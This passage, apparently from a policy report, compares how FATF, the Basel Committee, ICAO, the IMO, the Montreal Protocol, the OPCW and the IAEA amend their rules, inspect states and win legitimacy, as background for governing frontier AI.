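- **Poor countries.** In October 2024 the FATF (2024) narrowed the criteria for active review to its own members, most high-income countries, and others with financial assets of more than $10 billion, twice the previous threshold. It exempts the least developed countries unless it finds a significant risk, and can then give them two years of observation. It expects these changes to halve the number of low-capacity countries that it lists in this round.

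- **Closed accounts.** It now repeats in each grey-list statement that countries should not disrupt humanitarian aid or remittances. The lighter checks it adopted in February 2025 have the same purpose.

- **Charities.** In 2016 it dropped the claim that non-profits are particularly vulnerable, and in 2023 it revised Recommendation 8 again to require measures that are focused and proportionate. While Türkiye was on the grey list, the FATF urged it not to disrupt legitimate organisations.

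The first change will probably matter most because the FATF controls its own list, while the other two depend on banks and governments. A bank that can be fined for accepting the wrong customer, but faces no penalty for rejecting a good one, will tend to reject too many, whatever the FATF says in its statement.

### Russia and the limit of exclusion

The FATF's harshest measure against a member is to suspend or remove it. In June 2022, four months after the invasion of Ukraine, it barred Russia from leadership roles and from decisions on standards and evaluations. On 24 February 2023 it suspended Russia's membership, saying that the war ran counter to the FATF's principles and violated its members' commitment to international cooperation. The FATF confirmed after its June 2026 plenary that the suspension was still in force.

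The suspension barred Russia from the FATF's meetings, but Russia still has to apply the FATF's standards and pay its contribution. It also remains a full member of the Eurasian Group, the regional body for China, India and much of the former Soviet Union.

Ukraine has repeatedly asked the FATF to go further by putting Russia on the black list and so telling banks everywhere to restrict business with it. The FATF has not done so. Black-listing needs consensus among members, and China, India and others have kept close economic ties with Russia. Russia's isolation from Western banks came from individual governments' sanctions.

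An informal body can exclude a member when the others agree, but it can't make them shun it. Exclusion also weakens the body's influence over the excluded government, because a government without a seat has less reason to care what the others think of it.

### Banking without a blacklist

The Basel Committee has never named a country as non-cooperative. When a country does badly in one of its reviews, the Committee publishes the grade and takes no further action. Pressure on the country comes mainly from regulators who control access to markets its banks want to enter.

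This kind of pressure helped produce the first Basel capital standard. In January 1987, American and British regulators announced a joint proposal for bank capital. Foreign banks could expect to have to meet it to operate in New York and London. Japan had a strong reason to negotiate because its banks had little capital and were expanding abroad. The committee agreed on a common standard in 1988.

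In 1991 regulators in several countries closed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, a fraudulent bank that no authority had supervised as a whole. The US Congress then passed a law requiring foreign banks that want to open a branch in the United States to show, in normal cases, that their home authority supervises their entire business. The Federal Reserve did not accept that China's supervision met this test until May 2012, when it allowed a large Chinese bank to buy control of a small American one.

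The EU uses a milder version. If the Commission has not recognised a country's bank supervision as equivalent to the EU's, European banks must treat a loan to a bank there as a loan to an ordinary company. They usually have to hold more capital against it, so the foreign bank pays more to borrow.

The IMF and the World Bank do much of the checking of countries outside the Basel Committee. Since 1999 they have assessed financial systems under a joint programme, and these assessments often cover how well a country follows the committee's principles for bank supervision. In 2010 the IMF made regular assessments mandatory for the most important financial centres. It can also make better bank supervision a condition of a loan. Some of the Basel Committee's influence therefore comes from two treaty-based organisations that lend money.

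Refusing market access is a more precise sanction than a public list, because a regulator can refuse one bank, or one country's banks, without alarming everyone who trades with that country. But this sanction depends on having a market that others need, and a body for frontier AI would have to find something similar. It also puts little pressure on the largest markets. For example, no major regulator shut out the EU's banks over the EU's derivatives exemption.

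## What treaty-based organisations can do: quick amendment and inspection by right

A founding treaty is often slow to make because states have to negotiate, sign and ratify it. But many treaties let a council or committee change the technical rules under them without another round of ratification, so the usual objection that treaties are slow applies much less to those rules.

### How long a founding treaty takes

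The Chemical Weapons Convention is one of the slow treaties. Governments negotiated it in Geneva from 1980 to 1992 and opened it for signature in January 1993. It needed 65 ratifications and entered into force in April 1997, about 17 years after the talks began.

Other treaties were much quicker. Delegates in Chicago spent five weeks in late 1944 negotiating the treaty that founded ICAO, and it took effect in April 1947. The Montreal Protocol, under which countries phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, took effect in January 1989, less than 16 months after the first states signed it. The foreword to Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of case studies for AI policy, suggests that formal treaty commitments were more likely to win support in ICAO's founding years than they are today. The Montreal Protocol shows that a treaty can take effect quickly without a world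 war having just ended, although the protocol is also almost forty years old.

### How ICAO changes its rules

ICAO manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, on matters from pilots' licences to runway lights. They are in 19 annexes to the Chicago Convention and six sets of procedures. A new standard goes through these steps:

1. Technical panels draft it, and ICAO's main technical body, the Air Navigation Commission, reviews it and consults the member states. From first proposal to adoption, this typically takes about two years.

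2. The Council, a governing body of states that all the members elect, adopts the standard by a two-thirds vote. With 36 seats, that means 24 votes.

3. Member states then have about four months to disapprove. The standard fails only if more than half of them do, which would take 97 of the 193.

4. About four months later, states should start to apply it. A state that will not do so has to tell ICAO at least a month before that date how its own rules differ.

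States have never defeated an amendment at the third step in more than 70 years, according to ICAO. In 2017 the Council adopted a change to the licensing rules by 35 votes to none, according to the *Report on ICAO Council 210th session* by ULC, the Polish aviation authority. In March 2022 it adopted a common format for electronic pilot licences, along with other safety rules. Most of these changes were due to apply from 3 November, according to *ICAO Council adopts new amendments supporting electronic pilot licenses* (2022), an ICAO release on the website of KCAA, the Kenyan regulator.

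ICAO is therefore slower than the FATF at writing a standard but usually faster than the Basel Committee. Its bigger advantage is that all members have the same deadline, eight months after adoption, to apply the rule or state in writing that they don't, although in practice some states do neither.

A state can depart from most ICAO standards without breaking the Chicago Convention, provided it gives notice by filing a difference. But other states only have to recognise its licences and airworthiness certificates if these meet ICAO's minimum standards. If a country files a large difference, its airlines may therefore be unable to fly abroad, much as a badly supervised bank may be unable to open a branch in New York.

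### Tacit acceptance and the ozone treaty

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) learned from failure the value of letting amendments take effect by default. Under its 1960 convention on safety at sea, an amendment took effect only after two thirds of the parties had actively accepted it. The IMO adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none entered into force, mostly because governments did not get round to accepting them.

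The 1974 version of the convention introduced tacit acceptance for technical rules. An amendment now takes effect unless more than a third of the parties, or parties that together own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object by a deadline. After the attacks of September 2001, the IMO's members adopted new security rules for ships and ports in December 2002, and these took effect in July 2004. The FATF issued its text on terrorist financing within seven weeks of the attacks. The IMO took longer, but in under three years its rules were binding law for almost all of world shipping.

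The Montreal Protocol gives its parties an even stronger power. They can "adjust" the amounts and deadlines for chemicals that the protocol already covers. They try to reach consensus, but if they fail, two thirds of those voting can decide, as long as they include a majority of developing countries and a majority of the rest. The adjustment takes effect six months after the UN notifies the parties, and even those that voted against it have to comply. In November 1992 the parties used this power to move rich countries' deadline for ending production of CFCs, the best-known ozone-destroying chemicals, from 2000 to 1996.

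This power is narrow, which is probably why states accepted it. The parties need an ordinary amendment to add a new group of chemicals. In October 2016 they agreed to add HFCs, a group of refrigerants that warm the climate, and the United States ratified that amendment six years later.

| Treaty | From signature to entry into force | Who adopts a technical change | What can still stop it | Time until it takes effect |
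|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Convention (ICAO) | 2 years 4 months | Two thirds of the Council | Disapproval by more than half of the members | About 8 months |
| Safety at sea, 1974 (IMO) | 5 years 7 months | Two thirds of the parties voting | Objections from over a third of the parties, or from owners of half the world's tonnage | Usually 18 months or more |
| Montreal Protocol | 1 year 3 months | Consensus, or two thirds with both majorities | Nothing | 6 months from notification |
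| Chemical Weapons Convention | 4 years 3 months | The Executive Council recommends it | One objection sends it to a conference of all members | 6 months from notification |

None of these shortcuts applies to the main text of a treaty. In October 2016 ICAO's members signed a protocol to enlarge its Council from 36 to 40 states. The protocol needed 128 ratifications, and ICAO's *International community enhances governance of global aviation* (2026) reports that Ecuador supplied the last one on 12 June 2026. Ratification took nine years and eight months, although nobody seriously opposed the four extra seats. ICAO then called an extraordinary assembly for November 2026 to fill them, according to Centre for Aviation's *ICAO to elect four additional Council member states in Nov-2026* (2026).

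### Adding Novichok to the chemical weapons lists

The procedures above mostly deal with routine changes. The Chemical Weapons Convention had to cope with a change that one powerful member disliked.

On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed in secret. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The convention already prohibited the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. But the duties to declare chemicals and admit inspectors depend largely on three lists, called schedules, and the Novichoks were on none of them. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that Western governments knew about these agents by the 1990s but had kept them out of the negotiations, to protect their sources and avoid publicising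 a new class of weapon.

The amendment took the following course:

- **October 2018.** The United States, Canada and the Netherlands formally proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1, the strictest list.

- **30 November 2018.** Russia submitted a rival proposal with five parts.

- **14 January 2019.** The Executive Council, which has 41 member states, approved the joint proposal by consensus. Russia dissociated itself from the decision without blocking it.

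- **25 February 2019.** The Council rejected the Russian proposal, mainly because one of its five parts did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1.

- **9 April 2019.** Russia objected to the joint proposal within the 90 days the convention allows, and Burundi objected to the rejection of the Russian one. Both proposals therefore went to the annual conference of all members.

- **27 November 2019.** Russia had dropped the disputed part in September, and the conference adopted both proposals by consensus.

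- **7 June 2020.** The change took effect for all members, 180 days after the formal notification, as OPCW (2020) records. The OPCW, or Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, is the body that carries out the convention.

The process took 27 months from the attack, and no parliament had to ratify the change. More than seven months passed before anyone made a formal proposal. Several governments had called for an amendment in April 2018, but according to *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022), they did not fully appreciate that a member had to request one. Russia's objection added roughly another eight months, since the change could otherwise have taken effect around October 2019. The objection could not block the proposal, as it would have in Wassenaar, where every change needs consensus.

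If the conference had failed to reach consensus, it could have decided by a two-thirds majority vote. This probably encouraged Russia to compromise, and Russia also got most of what it wanted added to the list.

In August 2020, ten weeks after the new list took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that was not on any schedule, though it combined features of several newly listed chemicals. Kelle treats this as a limit of any system based on lists. Costanzi and Koblentz had already recommended adding more families of chemicals. The general ban still covered the attack, much as the FATF's broad duties still applied to new kinds of crypto-asset.

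### Nuclear safeguards

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The state declares all its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration roughly as auditors check a company's stock. They count and weigh fuel, take samples, seal containers and leave cameras running between visits. Duties are lightest for the five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, which include the states with the largest arsenals. These five accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer.

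Under an ordinary agreement, inspectors mostly visit agreed points in plants the state has declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings close to those they had been visiting. The IAEA's board responded in 1997 with a model Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must describe much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and the manufacture of key equipment. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site and take dust samples that may reveal undeclared enrichment. The state can shield commercial secrets as long as the inspectors can still answer the question that prompted the visit.

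More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary. Iran applied it for a few years from 2003 and again from 2016 until February 2021.

When a state breaks its agreement, the IAEA's 35-member board can declare it non-compliant and report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The inspectors cannot seize anything or force their way in.

### Chemical inspections and the one nobody requests

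The OPCW inspects private chemical plants as well as military sites where members have declared weapons or former weapons factories. It had carried out 3,518 weapons inspections and 4,891 industry inspections by the end of August 2025, according to its background paper for a UN conference, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2025). Its inspectors verified the destruction of all 72,304 tons of chemical weapons that members had declared. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI calls the Chemical Weapons Convention one of the most successful disarmament treaties.

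Syria shows what routine inspection can miss. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and submitted a false declaration of its weapons programme. By January 2016 the OPCW had verified the destruction of everything declared, but Syrian forces kept using chemical weapons, and the OPCW found them responsible for some of the attacks it documented. The OPCW's members could not make Syria comply, and serious cooperation began only after the government fell in December 2024.

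Under the convention, any member that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in that member's territory, declared or not. The accused state can't refuse, and the Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members, 31 of 41, vote against it within 12 hours. The state gets 12 hours' notice before the inspection team reaches the border. It can delay full entry to the site for up to 108 hours after the team arrives there, and it can cover sensitive equipment.

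By October 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect, no member had requested a challenge inspection. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) points out that members have asked for other missions instead. Britain, for example, invited OPCW experts to Salisbury to confirm what the poison was. Such a visit needs only the consent of the victim's government, but it can't show what is inside a laboratory in the suspected country.

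The accuser also takes risks. It may have to reveal its intelligence, and the accused state may respond with its own challenge. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the accused state used the 108 hours to clean up, that state can present itself as innocent. Each year without a request also makes the first one look more hostile.

*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) disputes these reasons and argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing suspected weapons sites.

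In March 2026 five European countries again chose a milder step, using the convention's clarification procedure to put questions to Russia. Britain accused Russia of "habitual use of prohibited chemicals" in its *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. The five countries sent their request on 5 March, and Russia had replied by 13 March, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation* (2026). France wrote to the OPCW about the matter again in May.

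### ICAO's audits

ICAO's safety audits are much more like the FATF's evaluations. The Chicago Convention gives ICAO no right to inspect a country's aviation authority, and for half a century ICAO did not inspect them systematically. In 1998 its members passed a resolution creating a compulsory audit programme, and audits began the following year. Each state signs a memorandum with ICAO that lets the auditors in.

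The auditors are ICAO staff and experts on loan from member states. They work through several hundred standard questions, such as whether the country's aviation authority has enough trained inspectors and whether it checks an airline properly before licensing it. They may visit airlines and airports, but only to assess how well the authority does its job. ICAO publishes a score for each country, and the world average has been close to 70% in recent years, so the legal duty to apply the standards has not made every country apply them.

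If auditors find a serious and immediate risk, ICAO flags it, and publishes the flag if the state doesn't fix the problem quickly. Thailand received a flag in June 2015 after an audit that January. Japan had already stopped Thai airlines from adding new flights, and in December the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which blocked new Thai services there. ICAO lifted its flag in October 2017, but the United States did not restore the rating until April 2025. ICAO published the finding, but other countries imposed the penalties, as with the FATF's lists.

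| Type of check | What it covers | Notice | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | Declared nuclear material and plants | Usually 24 hours to a week, with some surprise visits | Report to the Security Council |
| Additional Protocol | Other buildings and locations, in states that accept it | 24 hours, or 2 hours if inspectors are already on the site | The same |
| OPCW, routine | Declared military sites and chemical plants | 48 or 120 hours for most industrial plants | Loss of rights in the OPCW, report to the UN |
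| OPCW, challenge | Any place in a member state | 12 hours before arrival at the border | The same |
| ICAO audit | National aviation authority | Months | Corrective plan, public flag, restrictions by other states |

### Where the legal right runs out

A treaty binds only the states that join it. Israel has signed the Chemical Weapons Convention without ratifying it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons.

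Members can also leave. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, because they feared a Russian attack. They only had to give six months' notice.

Voting rules can let a determined minority or a superpower block a decision. In 2017 Russia used its Security Council veto to end a joint UN and OPCW investigation into who had used chemical weapons in Syria. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted by 82 to 24 to let the OPCW itself name those responsible. In November 2026 Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, with 46 votes, according to UNN's *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

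Tacit acceptance doesn't help if members won't adopt a rule in the first place. In October 2025 the IMO was due to adopt a charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions, which its environment committee had approved in April. The United States threatened supporters with sanctions and port fees, and members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

Funding is another weak point, because inspectors are expensive and a few states pay much of the bill. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid in full. Its director-general told staff that operations would pause in December. Work to destroy banned munitions in Syria may have to stop, just when a Syrian government is finally cooperating. *Chemical Security Is National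 Security* (Koblentz, 2026) adds that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. Members are legally required to pay, but they lose their vote only once they owe two full years' contributions.

Inspection by right has failed most plainly in Iran. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States later joined. The IAEA estimates that Iran then had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites since, and Western governments accused it of "stonewalling" at a board meeting in November 2026 (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Iran has also kept inspectors out of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared in 2025, according to Reuters'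 *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

The head of the IAEA called access "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)). Iran says talks on monitoring cannot proceed while it faces military threats (Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026)). Its ambassador said that blaming Iran for the disruption would be blaming the victim, according to the state broadcaster (PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)). The danger is real, since a second war damaged nuclear facilities again in 2026. But the safeguards agreement makes no exception for such danger, and nobody outside Iran can now confirm where the uranium is.

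### Which advantages need a treaty

A treaty does not by itself provide quick amendment or monitoring. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and has almost as many members as the Chemical Weapons Convention, but its founders gave nobody the power to inspect or to update its rules. Talks on a verification system collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

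Treaty-based organisations can amend rules quickly mainly because their members have delegated the power to do so. A council or a majority can decide for everyone, and silence counts as consent. An informal body could adopt the same voting rules. The FATF and the Basel Committee chose to work by consensus, and Wassenaar's members could have agreed on majority voting in 1996. A treaty adds a legal duty to comply for members who lose the vote. That duty matters a great deal under the Montreal Protocol, which doesn't let them opt out, but little in ICAO, where they can do so by filing a difference.

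Employing skilled staff doesn't require a treaty either. ICAO's audits rest on a resolution and a set of memoranda, and an informal body with enough money could hire permanent assessors instead of borrowing them from governments. A treaty does give an organisation a firmer claim to its members' contributions, although the OPCW's finances show that this claim may do little to get them paid.

A treaty matters most for getting inspectors into sites. A government can invite foreign inspectors without one, but it or a later government can cancel the invitation. Under a treaty, the inspectors don't have to negotiate each visit, and a state that refuses them has broken the law. Other states then have firmer grounds for sanctions and sometimes a forum where they can bring a case, which they couldn't do over a Basel standard. In May 2025, for example, ICAO's Council ruled that Russia had violated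 the Chicago Convention when a missile brought down a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine in 2014.

A right of entry is most useful with states that intend to comply and want others to believe it, as do most of the countries that received those 4,891 industry inspections. If a state has decided to cheat and refuses entry, the refusal gives other governments an early warning, and the response is up to them.

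## Winning acceptance from countries without a vote

Most of the countries that apply Basel or FATF standards had no vote on them. The Basel Committee's *Organisation and governance* lists members from 28 jurisdictions. Twenty-six of these are countries (the other two are the EU and Hong Kong), so 167 of the UN's 193 member states have no seat of their own. South Africa is the only African member, while eight EU countries have seats in addition to the EU's own.

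The FATF's members are 38 countries and territories and two regional organisations, the European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council. South Africa is again the only African member. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to the FATF's standards.

The FATF wants every country to comply with its standards and can list those that do not. The Basel Committee, by contrast, formally expects only its members and their internationally active banks to apply its standards. Even so, more than 100 countries adopted its 1988 capital accord, though unevenly, according to Barr and Miller (2006) in *Global Administrative Law*.

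A country without a vote can comment on drafts, adopt only the parts of a standard that suit it, or refuse the standard and accept the consequences. It can also join with others to move the subject to an organisation where they have votes, as developing countries are now trying to do with tax.

### The objections

The main objection to both bodies runs as follows:

1. People who have to live under a rule should have some say in it, at least through their own government.

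2. Basel and FATF standards apply in practice to people in countries outside the two bodies.

3. Those countries have no vote and little influence.

4. So the two bodies have no good claim to set rules for them.

Few people reject the first premise. The second is more open to doubt, because outsiders are legally free to ignore the standards. It is plainly true for the FATF, since a country that ignores its standards risks being listed, and partly true for the Basel Committee. Barr and Miller defend the committee but accept that pressure from the largest markets, the IMF and the World Bank left many countries little choice about the 1988 accord.

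*The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries* (2020), by Emily Jones and colleagues, contains case studies of how poorer countries responded to the later Basel II and III standards. Regulators often adopted parts of them to reassure foreign investors, earn the respect of other regulators or satisfy the IMF and the World Bank, even where simpler rules would have suited local banks better. Ethiopia, which kept foreign banks out, felt less of this pressure and mostly kept older rules. Concern for reputation is milder than fear of punishment, but these countries did not adopt the standards simply because they thought them sound.

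Another objection is that the standards favour rich members. While the Basel Committee was writing Basel II, the German government complained that the draft would make loans to small firms too expensive. In July 2002 the committee agreed to lower the capital requirement for these loans. Stephany Griffith-Jones and colleagues argued around the same time that the draft overstated the risk of lending to developing countries. A bank that lends in many regions is unlikely to see all its loans fail together, so it should need less capital. The committee made no adjustment for this, and no developing country had a seat at the time. Two cases prove little, but they are what we would expect if having a seat gives a country more influence over the standards.

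Alexander (2003), in *The Basel Committee and Global Governance*, argues that the committee's structure may have suited a group of rich countries writing standards for themselves, but does not suit standards with global reach. He thinks a more accountable process would also produce more efficient rules. If he is right, the committee could give more countries a say without making its rules worse.

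The complaint that parliaments receive a finished text is stronger for small countries than for large ones. The long American fights over Basel II and III show that a large country can still change the text. A small country can also depart from it, but other countries will not delay their own rules to wait.

More seats or more hearings would not satisfy critics who object to common standards of any kind, whether a committee or a treaty produces them. Jonathan Macey, an American law professor, argues that regulators agree on common standards to protect themselves from competition. If every country has the same rules, a bank can't escape bad ones by moving.

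### How much influence the banks have

The Institute of International Finance (IIF) is the main lobby for large international banks. Thirty-eight banks founded it in 1983, during the Latin American debt crisis, mostly to share information about the countries that owed them money. It now has about 400 members from more than 60 countries.

The Basel Committee's work helped turn the IIF into a lobby. Abraham Newman and Elliot Posner argue in *Voluntary Disruptions* (2018) that international soft law changes how an industry organises itself. Once the committee had set a common capital rule, large banks had a reason to lobby internationally as well as at home. The IIF could speak for many of them at once, which also made it useful to regulators.

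In 1993 the committee proposed a standard formula for the risk of losses on traded assets. Banks replied that their own models measured this risk better, and the final rule of 1996 let them use those models. The IIF then asked for the same freedom with ordinary loans. Basel II let large banks estimate how likely each borrower was to default, but they had to put their estimates into the committee's formula.

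Scholars disagree about how much of this the lobby achieved. Ranjit Lall, in *From Failure to Failure* (2012), argues that the large banks got their way because they reached the committee early, before smaller banks and developing countries understood what was at stake. Kevin Young, in *Transnational Regulatory Capture?* (2012), found that the banks had extensive access but often failed to get what they wanted. For example, the committee refused to let them rely fully on their own models for loans.

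Basel III is a better test, because the banks openly opposed much of it. In June 2010 the IIF forecast that the draft reforms would leave output in the United States, the euro area and Japan about 3% lower by 2015. A group of officials working for the regulators estimated that each extra percentage point of capital would reduce output by only about 0.2%. The committee still raised the requirements considerably, but it gave banks until 2019 to meet them in full, and the banks' opposition probably helped them get that extra time.

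Open consultation may help banks more than it helps poor countries. A large bank can pay a team to answer a long technical draft within 90 days, while a small central bank may have only a few people working on capital rules.

### Three defences

In *A New World Order* (2004), Anne-Marie Slaughter describes bodies like the Basel Committee as networks of national officials. On her account, the network has no power of its own, because each official answers to a government, legislature and courts at home, and a standard takes effect in a country only when that country adopts it. Citizens who dislike the result know whom to blame, which is harder with a distant international organisation. Slaughter did not think this was enough by itself, and also wanted officials to be more open about their work abroad and legislators to build their own networks.

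Her argument is weakest for central banks, because governments have deliberately made them independent. The US Congress cannot discipline the Federal Reserve by cutting its budget, since the Federal Reserve funds itself from the interest on its securities. The argument also offers little to a bank customer in Kenya, who has no influence over American or European officials. Slaughter could reply that Kenya's own officials decide whether to adopt the standard, but that reply depends on how free they are to refuse.

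Barr and Miller rely on procedure instead. They compare the Basel Committee with an American agency, which must publish a draft rule and consider public comments before deciding. The committee now does roughly the same. National regulators then publish their own drafts and take comments again, so critics get two chances to object. Barr and Miller add that in countries where a few insiders block reform, an international process can make domestic rule-making more open.

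This comparison leaves out the courts. An American agency that ignores a serious comment may lose a lawsuit, but nobody can sue the Basel Committee. The second, domestic round of comments has more force, as Michael Barr discovered when he later became the Federal Reserve's head of supervision and led the failed 2023 proposal for stricter capital rules.

Pauwelyn and colleagues question whether treaties deserve their better reputation. Traditional international law requires only state consent, which they call "thin". A government can give it without consulting the people affected, and a weak government may give it under pressure. They argue that the better informal bodies have to meet a more demanding test, "thick stakeholder consensus", which sets conditions for who takes part, how they decide and what they produce. They suggest this test may be morally superior to state consent.

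Informal bodies do not always pass this test. The Basel Committee comes fairly close on procedure because it consults the public. The FATF did not come close in October 2001, when it adopted its first rules on terrorist financing at a two-day meeting. Charities had no real chance to object to the recommendation that some governments later used against them.

### One standard for both kinds of body

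In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane propose a standard that does not depend on an institution's legal form. They ask whether democratic governments continue to consent to the institution, whether it respects basic human rights, whether it brings benefits that people would not otherwise get, and whether it keeps to its own rules and goals. Outsiders must also have enough information to judge all this and press for changes. Buchanan and Keohane consider the consent of states insufficient because many governments do not represent their people and weak ones often have little choice but to agree. They do not require global democracy because nobody currently knows how to bring it about.

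The table applies these criteria to the two informal bodies and to ICAO. The judgements are rough.

| Criterion | Basel Committee | FATF | ICAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent of democracies | Yes for members. Others can decline, at some cost | Yes for members. Others commit under the threat of listing | Yes, almost all have ratified |
| Basic human rights | No obvious problem | Some governments misused the rule on charities, which the FATF has since revised | No obvious problem |
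| Benefits | Probable, though its rules did not prevent the 2007–09 crisis | Better laws, but no proof of less money laundering | Clear, since airlines could hardly fly abroad without common rules |
| Keeping to its own rules | Members miss deadlines by years | Fairly good, but it has never listed a great power other than Russia | Some states neither apply a standard nor report a difference |
| Information for outsiders | Good on drafts, poor on the discussions | Good on final evaluations, poor on how ratings changed | Public scores for each country |

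ICAO does best at winning acceptance from countries without a vote, but mostly because its purpose is clear to everyone. The FATF's rules are the hardest to justify to these countries, because it puts more pressure on them than the Basel Committee does and has less evidence that its rules achieve their purpose.

Giving every state one vote would not ensure that people are fairly represented. In the UN General Assembly, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Countries with about 8% of the world's population could in theory form a two-thirds majority, and unelected governments have the same vote as elected ones. Some treaties give states unequal votes. At the IMF, the United States has about 16.5% of the votes, and the most important decisions need 85%, so it can block them alone.

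### What the remedies cost in speed

The Basel Committee had members from 13 countries when Barr and Miller wrote about it. It doubled in size in 2009, adding Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa, among others. In 2014 it added EU institutions and a second Indonesian authority, but no new countries.

Enlarging the Basel Committee does not seem to have slowed it much. Basel II took five years with 13 countries, while Basel III took just over two years with 27 jurisdictions. The financial crisis explains much of the difference, but the worst later dispute, over the output floor, divided founding members.

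It is less clear how much influence the new members gained. Andrew Walter found in *Emerging Countries and Basel III* (2016) that they still took little part in the debates. Enlargement also can't help the poorest countries while the Basel Committee's *Charter* bases new seats on the importance of a country's banks, regardless of how much the standards affect that country.

Supervisors from outside the committee can discuss new work with it at an early stage through the Basel Consultative Group. The group includes authorities from 48 countries, 32 of which have no seat on the committee, as well as the IMF, the World Bank and regional groups of supervisors. An official from South Africa and one from a group of offshore financial centres co-chair it. The talks can run alongside the drafting, so they need not cause delay, but the committee can ignore what it hears.

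**Published comments.** This remedy has taken the most time. The Basel Committee published three full drafts of Basel II, in 1999, 2001 and 2003. The second drew more than 250 comments, and the committee postponed the start from 2004 to 2005, and later to the end of 2006. A second draft of the FATF's payment rule added about a year. Some of that time was useful, because a rule that banks couldn't follow would have needed correcting anyway.

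Nine regional bodies connect the FATF with countries outside it, in regions such as eastern and southern Africa, the Caribbean, and Asia and the Pacific. Their members evaluate one another against the FATF's standards and vote on the reports. Each body can also send a delegation to the FATF's plenary, which can comment on drafts but takes no part in decisions. Since October 2024 the FATF has also invited a few countries and territories from these bodies as guests, starting with Senegal and the Cayman Islands.

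The FATF still writes the standards itself, so the regional bodies do not slow that work. They do make evaluation slower and less consistent, because each body needs trained assessors and some have few. In effect, countries outside the FATF have a real say in how its rules apply to their neighbours but very little in what the rules are.

### Tax: from the OECD to the UN

In international tax, outsiders have gone further and are trying to replace the forum. The League of Nations drew up the first model tax treaties in 1928 to stop two countries from taxing the same income (Bajpai 2026, *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*). The OECD took over the work after the Second World War, and its model became a common starting point for tax treaties, including those of poor countries that were not members. Many of these countries think the model gives too much of the tax to the country where a company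 is based and too little to the countries where it does business.

After the financial crisis, the G20 asked the OECD to stop multinationals from shifting profits to tax havens. About 44 countries agreed on a package of measures in 2015. The next year, the OECD opened the follow-up work to others through the Inclusive Framework. New members could take part as equals, but first had to accept four minimum standards that most of them had not helped to write. The group has grown to 147 members, according to the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2025).

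In October 2021, 136 of the group's 140 members at the time agreed on two reforms. Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka declined. The first reform would let countries tax part of the profits of the largest companies according to where their customers are. It has not taken effect because it needs a multilateral treaty, which governments have still not opened for signature. The second is a minimum tax of 15% on large multinationals, which each country can write into its own law from a common model without a treaty. Grant Thornton's *Taxwriters cheer OECD Pillar 2* notes that many countries did so from 2024. That was little more than two years after the agreement.

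Suppose a company earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. Ignoring deductions, it pays €5 million, which is €10 million short of the 15% minimum. The low-tax country can collect the €10 million through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can collect it, and if that country doesn't either, other countries where the company operates can.

The United States had supported the agreement but never put it into law, and in January 2025 President Trump rejected it. That June, the G7 agreed to exempt American multinationals from minimum taxes imposed by other countries, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OECD finalizes deal on global minimum tax with US carveout*. The whole Inclusive Framework accepted an exemption on 5 January 2026, and American business groups welcomed it, Bloomberg Government's *Business Cheers OECD Deal on ‘Side-by-Side’ Global Tax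 System* (2026) reports.

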